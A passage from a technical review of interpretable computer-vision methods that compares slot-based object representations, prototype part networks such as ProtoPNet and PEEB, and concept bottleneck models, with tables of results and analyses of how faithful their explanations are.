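| 2 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| 2 layers | 7 slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | 256 patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | 7 compressed vectors | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| 5 layers | 7 slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

A model given only the questions scored about 42%. The five-layer model scored 76.2% on the hard version when given the true properties of every object, so it would still make many errors even with a perfect encoder.

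On CLEVRTex, slots were clearly better than patches with the two-layer model. With the five-layer model, patches were better on the easy version, slots were better on the medium one, and the two tied on the hard one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior when generalisation is harder, but CLEVRTex is the most favourable to slots of the three worlds. In the other two, slots scored between 0.3 points below patches and 1.6 points above them with the two-layer model, and between 3.5 points below and 0.4 points above with the five-layer model.

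Slots beat the compressed vectors throughout CLEVRTex, so the number of vectors can't explain their advantage there. But some of the gain may come from extra training, since Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot encoder on the pictures of each version, while the compressing layer learned only from the questions. Seven slots also seem too few. With eleven, the five-layer model reached 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly above patches in all three versions.

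Slots helped most when model size, training data or computation was limited. In the easy version of MOVi-C, patches overtook slots only with the five-layer model and all 40,000 training pictures. In the easy version of Super-CLEVR, patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best accuracy, and with three times as much they were 3.5 points ahead. The computation figures cover only the answering model, not the training of the slot encoder.

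### Slots inside vision-language models

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained vision-language models with LLaVA's two-stage recipe, using either patches or slots as image tokens. Besides DINOSAURv2, they tested FT-DINO, which also fine-tunes the image encoder, and GLASS, which uses features from an image generator. GQA contains questions about attributes and relations in real photographs, and RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate a described object. The table gives accuracy in percent.

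| Image tokens | Phi-4, GQA | Phi-4, RefCOCO | Vicuna-7B, GQA | Vicuna-7B, RefCOCO | Qwen2.5-7B, GQA | Qwen2.5-7B, RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 61.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 61.9 | 69.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 53.7 | 31.0 | 56.8 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 29.6 |
| FT-DINO slots | 54.3 | 43.9 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| GLASS slots | 53.4 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 37.3 |

Slots scored 6 to 9 points lower than patches on GQA and 22 to 40 points lower on RefCOCO. A larger language model didn't close the gap. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7B version raised GQA accuracy from 54.0% to 61.9% with patches, but only from 49.5% to 54.5% with DINOSAURv2 slots. Slots also scored lower than patches when the encoder was CLIP. There are a few exceptions, mostly with the smallest language model, so the claim that patches do better in all settings is slightly too strong.

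The large loss on RefCOCO makes sense, because drawing a box requires exact edges and a slot summarises a whole object. Dev and colleagues also looked for the position signals that Assouel and colleagues had found in Qwen2-VL. Activity in layers 21 to 24 correlated with the position of the object in question at about 0.25 with patches, but the correlation stayed below 0.13 with slots. Both values are low, and the test used only 197 images, but the difference fits the RefCOCO results.

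### What goes missing, and when

To find out why slots did worse, Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced the slot with the average of the DINOv2 patch vectors inside the mask, so the number of vectors and the division of the picture stayed the same. MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning, POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, and CV-Bench tests counting and spatial judgement. The last column shows how often a linear classifier correctly predicted an object's category from its vector.

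| Masks | Vectors | MME | POPE | CV-Bench | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All patches | 1,661 | 86.8 | 59.2 | |
| DINOSAURv2 | Slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 | 62.8% |
| DINOSAURv2 | Patch averages | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 | 62.8% |
| FT-DINO | Slots | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 | 49.1% |
| FT-DINO | Patch averages | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 | 61.2% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that slot encoding destroys information. Their figures support this for FT-DINO but hardly for DINOSAURv2, whose slots did about as well as simple averages of the original DINOv2 features. FT-DINO's slots come from a fine-tuned encoder, so comparing them with those averages changes both the encoder and the way features are combined. For DINOSAURv2, most of the loss comes from compressing the image into seven vectors, whether by slot attention or by averaging.

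Giving FT-DINO more slots, 64 or 144, barely changed its scores on these three tests. But it was trained with only seven, so a model trained with more might do better.

The averages also provide some evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps. FT-DINO's masks fit objects better than DINOSAURv2's, and averages of the same features scored higher on all three tests when taken over FT-DINO's masks. This comparison covers only two sets of masks.

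Patches may not need slots to tell objects apart, however. Dev and colleagues used a probe that estimates whether two patches belong to the same object:

$$p=\sigma\left(x_i^{\top}Wx_j+b\right)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. For slots, two patches counted as belonging together if they were assigned to the same slot. On COCO photographs, the probe was right 79.2% of the time for small objects, 79.6% for medium ones and 71.1% for large ones. FT-DINO's slots scored 69.8%, 76.9% and 75.4%. But the probe learned from photographs in which people had outlined the objects, while the slot models grouped patches without labels. The result shows that patch vectors contain information about object boundaries, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 sorts patches into objects by itself.

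### Why the studies disagree

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) also put slots into LLaVA-type models and call slots competitive with patches. Their numbers are close to those of Dev and colleagues. With the language model Qwen2-7B, GQA accuracy was 61.8% for 196 DINOv2 patches and 56.3% for seven DINOSAURv2 slots. Singh and colleagues' own model, which reconstructs pixels and two kinds of features, reached 58.3%.

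"Competitive" here takes into account how few tokens the slots use. A model that Singh and colleagues gave random noise instead of image tokens scored 40.3%. Patches added 21.5 points to that score and the best slots added 18.0, which is over four fifths of the gain with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. On NaturalBench, whose questions require the image, the slots kept only about two thirds of the patches' gain over noise. They were also worse at rejecting altered captions in SugarCrepe (83.2% against 88.1%), which is disappointing for a method meant to keep attributes with their objects.

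So the real disagreement is between these two studies and Kapl and colleagues, whose set-up differs in almost every respect.

| | Kapl and colleagues | Dev and colleagues, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | Synthetic, 3 to 6 objects | Mostly photographs |
| Slot encoder's training | The same synthetic world | Mostly COCO photographs |
| Answering model | New transformer, 2 or 5 layers | Pretrained language model, up to 7 billion parameters |
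| Its visual training | 40,000 pictures of one world | About 1.2 million varied examples |
| Measure | Fixed answers, unseen combinations | Mostly standard benchmarks, free-form answers |

The answering model and its training data probably explain much of the difference. In Kapl and colleagues' results, the advantage of slots shrinks as the answering model grows and the training pictures become more varied. A vision-language model is much larger still, and its training pictures are much more varied. Slots partly sort the picture into objects in advance, which helps a small model, but a large one can learn to find the right patches itself, as Assouel and colleagues showed for Qwen2-VL.

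The results also depend on the pictures. Seven slots are enough for six objects and a background, and a slot in CLEVRTex has to record little more than a shape, size, material and position. A street scene contains more objects, and a question about it may concern the lettering on a sign. The measures also favour different representations, since RefCOCO rewards exact positions and Kapl and colleagues' questions don't.

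No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The benchmarks for vision-language models also don't control which combinations appeared in training, so slots might still help with new combinations in photographs. For general use in a vision-language model, though, the evidence currently favours patches.

### Can anyone read or edit a slot?

A less accurate representation could still be worth using if people could understand it better. None of the three studies tested this, either by having people interpret slots or by editing a slot to see whether the answer changed as expected.

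Singh and colleagues came closest to a test of faithfulness. For each question in GQA, they knew which objects the answer depended on. They picked the slots to which the model's output was most sensitive, as many as there were relevant objects, and measured how well these slots' masks covered the objects:

$$\text{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat y_n=y_n)\;\text{IoU}\left(\text{top slots}_n,\ \text{relevant objects}_n\right)$$

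The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. IoU is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. With Qwen2-7B, the best model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly and had an AwGA of 15.9%, so the average overlap among its correct answers was only 22%. A version of the score that ignores which slots mattered for the answer gives an overlap of 58%.

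This suggests that a slot covering the cube is often not the one that most affects an answer about the cube. A reader who looked only at the masks could be misled about what the model used. The measure relies on gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change. A second way of calculating each slot's influence gave even lower scores. Removing the slots and checking whether the answers change would be more convincing.

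Slots are also hard to read because a slot's mask shows where the object is but not what it is. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) gives the example of a slot for an apple, which could stand for the fruit, the company or any round thing. Slots for similar objects don't necessarily lie close together either. *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) plots slots from simple scenes, and those from an ordinary slot model did not form clear groups by property.

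*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) makes slots easier to inspect by dividing each one into blocks, which should separate properties such as colour and shape, and then grouping similar blocks into numbered concepts. A person can look at examples of a concept, swap it for another and see the redrawn picture, or merge two concepts that both mean purple. The paper rates ordinary slot attention as only partly inspectable and not revisable, but this is a judgement about the design, not a finding from a user study.

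Editing tests show that a named part of a slot may not control the property it is named for. Invariant Slot Attention (ISA), an earlier method, gives every slot separate values for appearance, position and scale. In *GeoCo-SAVi*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the scale and measured the size of the redrawn object. Doubling the scale should double the object's radius, but in ISA the radius grew by only about 7%. Editing position worked much better, but giving one object another's appearance could also move it.

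The paper's own model, GeoCo-SAVi, changes the decoder so that the scale sets how widely it samples around the object's position. Training also penalises any distance between that position and the centre of the drawn object, and applies the same penalty after swapping appearances between objects. Doubling the scale then roughly doubled the radius in simple scenes and increased it by about 85% in more complex videos.

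Huang, Wang and colleagues worked only with synthetic scenes, and these scores cover only the edited object, so they would not reflect unwanted changes to its neighbours. The model's own decoder also generated the edited images. The experiments did not test whether a vision-language model would describe a larger cube after the same edit. That would require passing the edited slots to a language model and reading its answers.

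## Do part-based classifiers rely on the parts they show?

Singh and colleagues found that a slot can outline an object well and still have little effect on the answer. Part-based classifiers are designed to prevent this by calculating the answer from scores for individual parts. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It classifies photographs, for example by bird species, and as an explanation it shows a patch of the photograph next to a similar patch from a training photograph. ProtoPNet uses no text, but the later model PEEB matches parts with words.

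### From patches to a species

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how ProtoPNet works. An image encoder turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, for example seven by seven. The model also has a fixed number of learned vectors for each class, called prototypes. It compares every grid vector $z$ with every prototype $p$:

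$$s=\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small, so the similarity $s$ is high when the two vectors are close. Each prototype's similarities across the grid form a map, and the highest value on the map is the prototype's score for the photograph. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

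Training first moves the grid vectors closer to prototypes of the right class and further from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from a training photograph of its class, so that every prototype can be shown as a real patch. The last step adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that drives many of them to zero.

Suppose the model classifies birds into two species and has one prototype for each, a cardinal's crest and a blue jay's wing. A new photograph has three patches with these invented squared distances to the prototypes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

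| Patch | Distance to crest | Similarity to crest | Distance to jay's wing | Similarity to jay's wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.1 | 2.30 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Wing | 3 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Background | 4 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.28 |

The crest prototype scores 2.30 and the wing prototype 0.68. The cardinal's score is therefore 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.68 = 1.96 and the blue jay's is 0.68 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.47, so the probability of a cardinal is 0.92. The explanation shows the head next to the cardinal's crest.

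A reader can check the whole sum when there are only two prototypes, but with more, the explanation shows only the highest-scoring few, which may not be enough to determine the predicted class. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives an example with two penguin species. A reader who sees only that the emperor penguin's beak scored 8 knows that no other prototype scored more than 8. But if both of the royal penguin's prototypes also scored 8, the model could still predict royal penguin.

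Real models have many more prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. On average, 1,348 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest score in a photograph. Over 99% of the final weights were close to zero, which left about 14 prototypes with larger weights for each species, so most of the active prototypes had almost no effect on the predicted species' total. They could still affect the totals of the other 199 species.

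### Replacing patches with descriptions

A prototype has no name, and nobody can edit it directly. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, used written descriptions instead. GPT-4 described 12 body parts of each species, such as a "stout, conical, and orange" beak for the cardinal. PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a model that finds objects and parts from their names. For each part name, it picks the best-matching patch vector. One small network turns this vector into a box, and another turns it into a vector $v_k$ for comparison with the descriptions:

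$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{12}v_k\cdot t_{c,k}$$

Here $t_{c,k}$ is the text vector for part $k$ of species $c$. PEEB combines part decomposition with explicit alignment because each image part has its own text.

After training on about 235,000 bird photographs, PEEB identified 64.3% of CUB's test photographs correctly, compared with 52.0% for CLIP. Fine-tuning on CUB and using a higher resolution raised PEEB's accuracy to 88.8%, close to the 90.1% of the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. But when the training data contained none of CUB's species, its accuracy was only 17.9%. PEEB therefore identifies unfamiliar birds poorly from descriptions alone, though CLIP did worse (6.0%) with scientific names, which were probably rare in its training data.

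PEEB depends on its text descriptions. When Pham and colleagues swapped descriptions between species at random, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 0.9%, close to guessing. An earlier method that adds descriptions to the species names in CLIP's prompts lost less than one point, so it was relying on the names. Users can also add a species to PEEB without retraining the model. In one example, the researchers copied the description of an indigo bunting and edited the throat and wings, and PEEB correctly labelled a photograph of an eastern bluebird.

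Edits don't always work this well, because PEEB may have learned a different meaning for the words. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 20 species by hand and found errors in 45% of them. GPT-4 had described blue, cinnamon and yellow bellies as creamy white. A model trained on these descriptions learns to connect "creamy white" with several colours, so correcting the text after training can make the model less accurate. The researchers therefore checked which wordings PEEB responded to properly and replaced the descriptions of only 17 species. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points on those species and by 0.8 points overall.

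PEEB also depends on finding the parts. When a part is hidden, PEEB still picks a patch for it and may give that patch a score, which makes species harder to tell apart. Accuracy is also lower for small birds. On iNaturalist, a harder set of photographs, it was 25.7% overall and 42.6% when the bird's bounding box covered more than 200 by 200 pixels.

Wrong boxes don't seem to explain PEEB's mistakes on CUB, however. Boxes missed the point people had marked for the part 16.5% of the time in misclassified photographs and 16.1% in correctly classified ones. Pham and colleagues conclude that most mistakes come from matching parts with descriptions. But if a wrong box makes so little difference, the box may not show where the evidence came from. The nape's box missed the marked point in 69% of the correctly classified photographs. PEEB also reached 45.4% accuracy using only the part that is visible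 most often. One part may be enough to recognise many species, or its vector may contain information about the rest of the bird.

### Does a prototype stand for one part?

An explanation is easier to follow if a prototype always shows the same part. Purity, as *ProtoQuant* (2026) defines it, is the share of a prototype's ten most similar patches that show the same labelled part. If eight show a wing and two show a tail, purity is 0.8. Consistency measures whether the prototype shows the same part across the test photographs, and stability measures whether it still does after small changes to the photograph. *OPAL* (2026) notes that, of the five datasets it uses, only CUB, a set of bird photographs, has the part labels these measures require. Most of the evidence is therefore about birds.

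Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. PIP-Net treats each dimension of the grid vectors as a prototype instead of having separate prototype vectors. It pushes every patch to match only one prototype, and to match the same one after changes in colour or position. The purity values below come from *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), and the other numbers come from Schlinge and colleagues. All are for CUB and the same type of encoder, but they come from different training runs.

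| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.35 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0.63 |

PIP-Net has the highest accuracy and purity, and its purity reaches 0.84 with a newer encoder. But when Schlinge and colleagues checked all the test photographs instead of only the ten nearest patches, consistency was low for all three models, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. A prototype that seemed to show one part in a single photograph usually covered several parts across the test set.

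Some of this drop probably comes from how consistency is measured. Schlinge and colleagues calculate how often each part falls inside the prototype's box, then average over the parts. If the box contains the beak in all 100 photographs and the tail in one, the average is at most (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5, although the prototype is almost perfectly consistent. They also used a coarser grid than PIP-Net's developers did, which may blur small parts together. Their finding is still a good reason to distrust the top ten patches, which are by definition the cleanest cases.

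Some prototypes show the background. ProtoPNet's developers proposed removing these after training, but when Schlinge and colleagues tried this on CUB, they removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the rest overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that background prototypes had mattered. However, the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy didn't fall on NICO, a dataset of animals in varied surroundings. Shared prototypes overlapped the background more on CUB, probably because the same sky or foliage appears behind many species.

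Other prototypes repeat each other. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) show a bird whose four most active prototypes include three near the wing. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) explains that prototypes drift towards the most distinctive region, and that the penalties meant to spread them out are too weak to counter the classification loss. Zhu, Fan and colleagues instead group each class's patch vectors into clusters of about equal size and use each cluster's average as a prototype. This spreads the prototypes over the bird, but equal clusters may also split a large wing in two or combine several small parts.

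### Can people use and correct prototypes?

Michalski and colleagues tried to repair mixed prototypes with the help of 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. An algorithm selected the ten PIP-Net prototypes in each dataset that seemed most mixed. Participants agreed that 92% of the selected bird prototypes were mixed, 86% for cars and 71% for pets. They then sorted the patches of each mixed prototype into two groups, such as heads and wings. The method copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged at this stage.

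Participants rated 88% of the split prototypes as more consistent for birds, 84% for cars and 80% for pets. These ratings may be too favourable, because participants were judging splits they had just made and had no random splits to compare them with. For pets, participants agreed with each other on only 50% of the labels, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two things. When the algorithm chose the groups itself, average purity on CUB rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy did not fall. On artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

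People's ratings of a prototype's consistency don't show whether they understand it. *DisParQ* (2026) reports a study of 120 people that included questions with right answers and hid which method had produced each prototype. Participants answered 69% correctly with prototypes from DisParQ, the paper's own method, 60% with PIP-Net's and 52% with those of a third method, CFM. All three results were above chance, but participants still answered almost a third of the questions incorrectly with the best prototypes.

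In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find and remove bad prototypes. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 CUB species, with a different colour for each species, so that ProtoPNet learned prototypes for the squares. Then 31 participants removed every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

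Setting a prototype's weight to zero can harm accuracy, so the software searches for other weights that make up for the loss. It keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed and approximates the set of final weights $w$ that perform almost as well as the best ones, $w^*$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*)\le\theta-\ell(w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss $\ell$ rises as the weights move away from $w^*$, and $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss. To remove a prototype, the software looks for weights in this set that give that prototype a weight of zero. If none exist, the software warns the user that removal would harm the model.

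Participants removed an average of 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. Accuracy on held-out photographs fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 when the researchers only set the same prototypes' weights to zero. People without training in machine learning can therefore act on these explanations, at least when the fault is a bright square. But stable accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores the squares, because the remaining prototypes' vectors may also contain information about them.

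Donnelly and colleagues also used the software on a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes. They removed nine that looked irrelevant or repetitive, and accuracy changed from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned them against removing a tenth suspicious prototype, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. The explanation had exposed a possible fault that the model depended on, but removing prototypes couldn't fix it.

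Medical prototypes are harder to judge, because most people can't tell whether a patch of a scan is relevant. For the thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained ProtoPNet to classify breast masses in mammograms and asked a radiologist to judge the quality of the prototypes, whether they were active in clinically sensible places, and whether the explanations as a whole were relevant. Carloni concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's viewpoint, but one person's ratings can't show whether other radiologists would agree. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) is less favourable. It compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model on mammograms and found that all three have too many irrelevant prototypes, and that even the relevant ones are not fully pure.

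### When similar vectors come from different-looking patches

Prototype explanations assume that patches with similar vectors also look similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that patches can look different but have similar vectors, or look similar but have different ones. In one experiment, they took photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head with a head prototype, and changed pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice. The model then matched the prototype with the bird's stomach instead. It still named the right species, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

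In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files. ProtoPNet then matched compressed test photographs with sensible prototypes, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same. The model had used traces of compression to recognise these species, while its explanations showed ordinary parts of birds. The researchers illustrate both effects with examples and don't measure how often explanations fail on ordinary photographs.

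Both failures are possible because training only requires distances that separate the classes. Anything that helps separate them can affect the vectors, including patterns that people can't see. A grid vector also contains information from outside its patch, as do the region vectors in models that match words with regions.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much part-based vision transformers depend on this outside information. They ran the encoder on each region that a model uses in its explanations, with all other patches removed. If the evidence came from those regions, accuracy should have changed little. On CUB, it fell by 33 points for Zhu, Fan and colleagues' method, 40 for a version of ProtoPNet and 82 for ProtoViT, leaving ProtoViT close to chance.

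Some of this fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input, as in deletion tests, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on isolated regions. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy. They also replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, and in the examples they show, existing models still gave the part 75–95% of its original score. Some of that score may be a baseline, since even unrelated patches score above zero (in the cardinal example, the background scored 0.22 for the crest). The fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that these classifiers rely on more than the parts they show.

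### Do the repairs work?

Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered photographs, including ones with deliberately misleading noise, but its accuracy fell. Schlinge and colleagues tested three models with mild noise, blur, compression and colour changes, and PIP-Net was the most stable, as its training would lead us to expect. Neither training method stops a patch vector from carrying information about other parts.

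Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by encoding six parts separately. Some evidence may depend on two parts together, so the model also computes a score for each of the 15 pairs:

$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{(u,v)}z_c^{(uv)}$$

The model's score for class $c$ is a sum of terms, one for each part $k$ and each pair $(u,v)$, and each term uses only the patches of its own part or pair. In the model's explanations, the size of a part's score predicted the effect of removing that part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for other models. This high correlation is largely a result of the design, but it is what someone needs to predict the model's behaviour.

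The gain in faithfulness doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. IsoPartFormer had higher average accuracy over 11 datasets than the models that let information leak between parts, though its very large encoder may be part of the reason. Its separation of parts is not quite complete, because it divides the bird into parts using features computed from the whole photograph. The outline of a wing may therefore still depend on what surrounds it.

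Encoding each part alone also shows only where the evidence came from. A wing could still match a prototype because of JPEG traces within it. From PEEB's descriptions, a reader would at least know which property the match is supposed to involve, but nobody has combined them with isolated parts. PEEB takes its part vectors from a vision transformer that processes the whole bird, so a high score for "orange beak" may come partly from the wings.

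## Can a layer of named concepts be trusted and corrected?

PEEB's users can rewrite the description of a species, but the change applies to every photograph. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which Koh and colleagues popularised in 2020, also let users correct the model's output for a single photograph. A CBM first scores the photograph on a fixed list of concepts, such as "striped chest", and then predicts the label from those scores. If a score looks wrong, a user can change it and get a new prediction.

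### Correcting one concept

A CBM has two parts:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The concept encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of scores $\hat c$, usually between 0 and 1. The label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a label $\hat y$. The predictor is often a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept contributes.

Suppose a CBM has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows and misses a Savannah sparrow's striped chest. The numbers below are invented, and positive contributions favour the Savannah sparrow.

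| | Weight | Score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Starting value | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.2 | 2.5 |

A total of −0.2 gives the Savannah sparrow a probability of 0.45, so the model picks the wrong species. Setting "striped chest" to 1 raises the probability to 0.92.

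*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from making such corrections. Of the 705 participants, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 sorted photographs of these two sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. One group had no help, a second saw the model's label, a third also saw six concepts, and a fourth could also change the concepts.

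For the emails, the four groups were right 76%, 81%, 83% and 83% of the time. The last three did not differ significantly, so the concepts added little to the label overall. But they did help people notice the model's mistakes. When the model got an email wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. People who could change concepts mostly changed ones that the model had got wrong.

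Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that correctable concepts can make people more accurate than the label alone does, but only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. The evidence for the last condition is weaker, because participants chose whether to change anything, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

The experiment also used a CBM that suits corrections. Bogani and colleagues trained its two parts separately, so the label predictor learned from true concept labels. Corrected concepts are therefore the kind of input it was trained on, which is not the case for many other CBMs.

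### How a concept score can give away the class

Other training methods tie the two parts together. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the encoder's scores instead of the true concepts. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

$$L=\lambda L_c+L_y$$

where $L_c$ is the error on the concepts, $L_y$ is the error on the label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If $\lambda$ is small, the encoder can reduce the total by putting information about the label into a concept score, even if it has nothing to do with the concept. This is leakage.

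Take three sparrows and the single concept "striped chest", again with invented scores.

| Species | Striped chest? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | Yes | 0.95 |
| Song sparrow | Yes | 0.75 |
| Chipping sparrow | No | 0.05 |

A reader would take 0.95 and 0.75 to mean that both birds probably have stripes on their chests. The label predictor can also use the difference between the scores to tell the two species apart, although the presence of stripes doesn't distinguish them. If a person correctly confirms the song sparrow's stripes by changing 0.75 to 1, the model will change its answer from the correct species to "Savannah sparrow".

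This can happen in trained models too. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two CBMs on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Both predicted the concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. After the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model trained with $\lambda=0.1$ matched a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the model trained with $\lambda=0.01$ scored 67 percentage points lower.

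Since accuracy can't reveal leakage, Parisini and colleagues propose two measures of it. The first, concepts-task leakage, compares how much the score and the true concept reveal about the label:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the three sparrows are equally common, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. The true concept removes 0.92 bits of it and the leaky score removes all 1.58, so the leakage is 0.66/1.58, or 0.42.

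The second measure, interconcept leakage, asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\right),\qquad r(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

If striped chests and white throats occur independently, $r(c_i,c_j)$ is 0. If a model's "white throat" score still rises and falls with its "striped chest" score, $r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)$ and the leakage are both above 0.

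Both measures help predict how much accuracy a model loses when someone replaces its scores with the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the first measure and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the second. On the CUB bird photographs, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67, compared with 0.44 for an earlier measure.

Because the measures look at one score or one pair at a time, they can miss information that only several scores together reveal. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead consider all the scores at once:

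$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

This is how much someone who already knows every true concept can still learn about the label from the scores. For the sparrows it is 0.67 bits. The quantity is harder to estimate, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) have much more room for leakage. They compute two vectors for each concept, $v_i^{+}$ for when it is present and $v_i^{-}$ for when it is absent, and mix them according to the score:

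$$v_i=\hat c_i\,v_i^{+}+(1-\hat c_i)\,v_i^{-}$$

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors instead of the scores. To correct a concept, a person sets $\hat c_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the model computes both vectors from the photograph, so two birds with the same score can have different vectors. The difference can help the label predictor identify the species, and a reader who sees only the scores will miss it.

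### What concept scores respond to on CUB

CUB is the standard image dataset for CBMs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of CBMs' accuracy on CUB comes from the concepts. One person marked 312 attributes in each of the dataset's 11,788 photographs. Researchers usually reduce these to 112 concepts and give all photographs of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote. A photograph that shows only a bird's head therefore still has labels for its tail.

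The shared labels agree with the original ones for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and for about 84% of those where the annotator was certain. The two sometimes differ because a labelled part is out of sight, a bird is unlike most of its species, or an annotator made a mistake. CBMs match the shared labels about 95% of the time. A model that judged only what is visible would probably do worse, but one that recognised the species and filled in its usual concepts could match them this often.

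Saralajew and colleagues then tried to identify the species from the original concept labels, without the photographs. Their best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. They don't consider 37.5% a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label can't record how orange a beak is. But the gap is too large to credit the extra accuracy to the concepts without checking.

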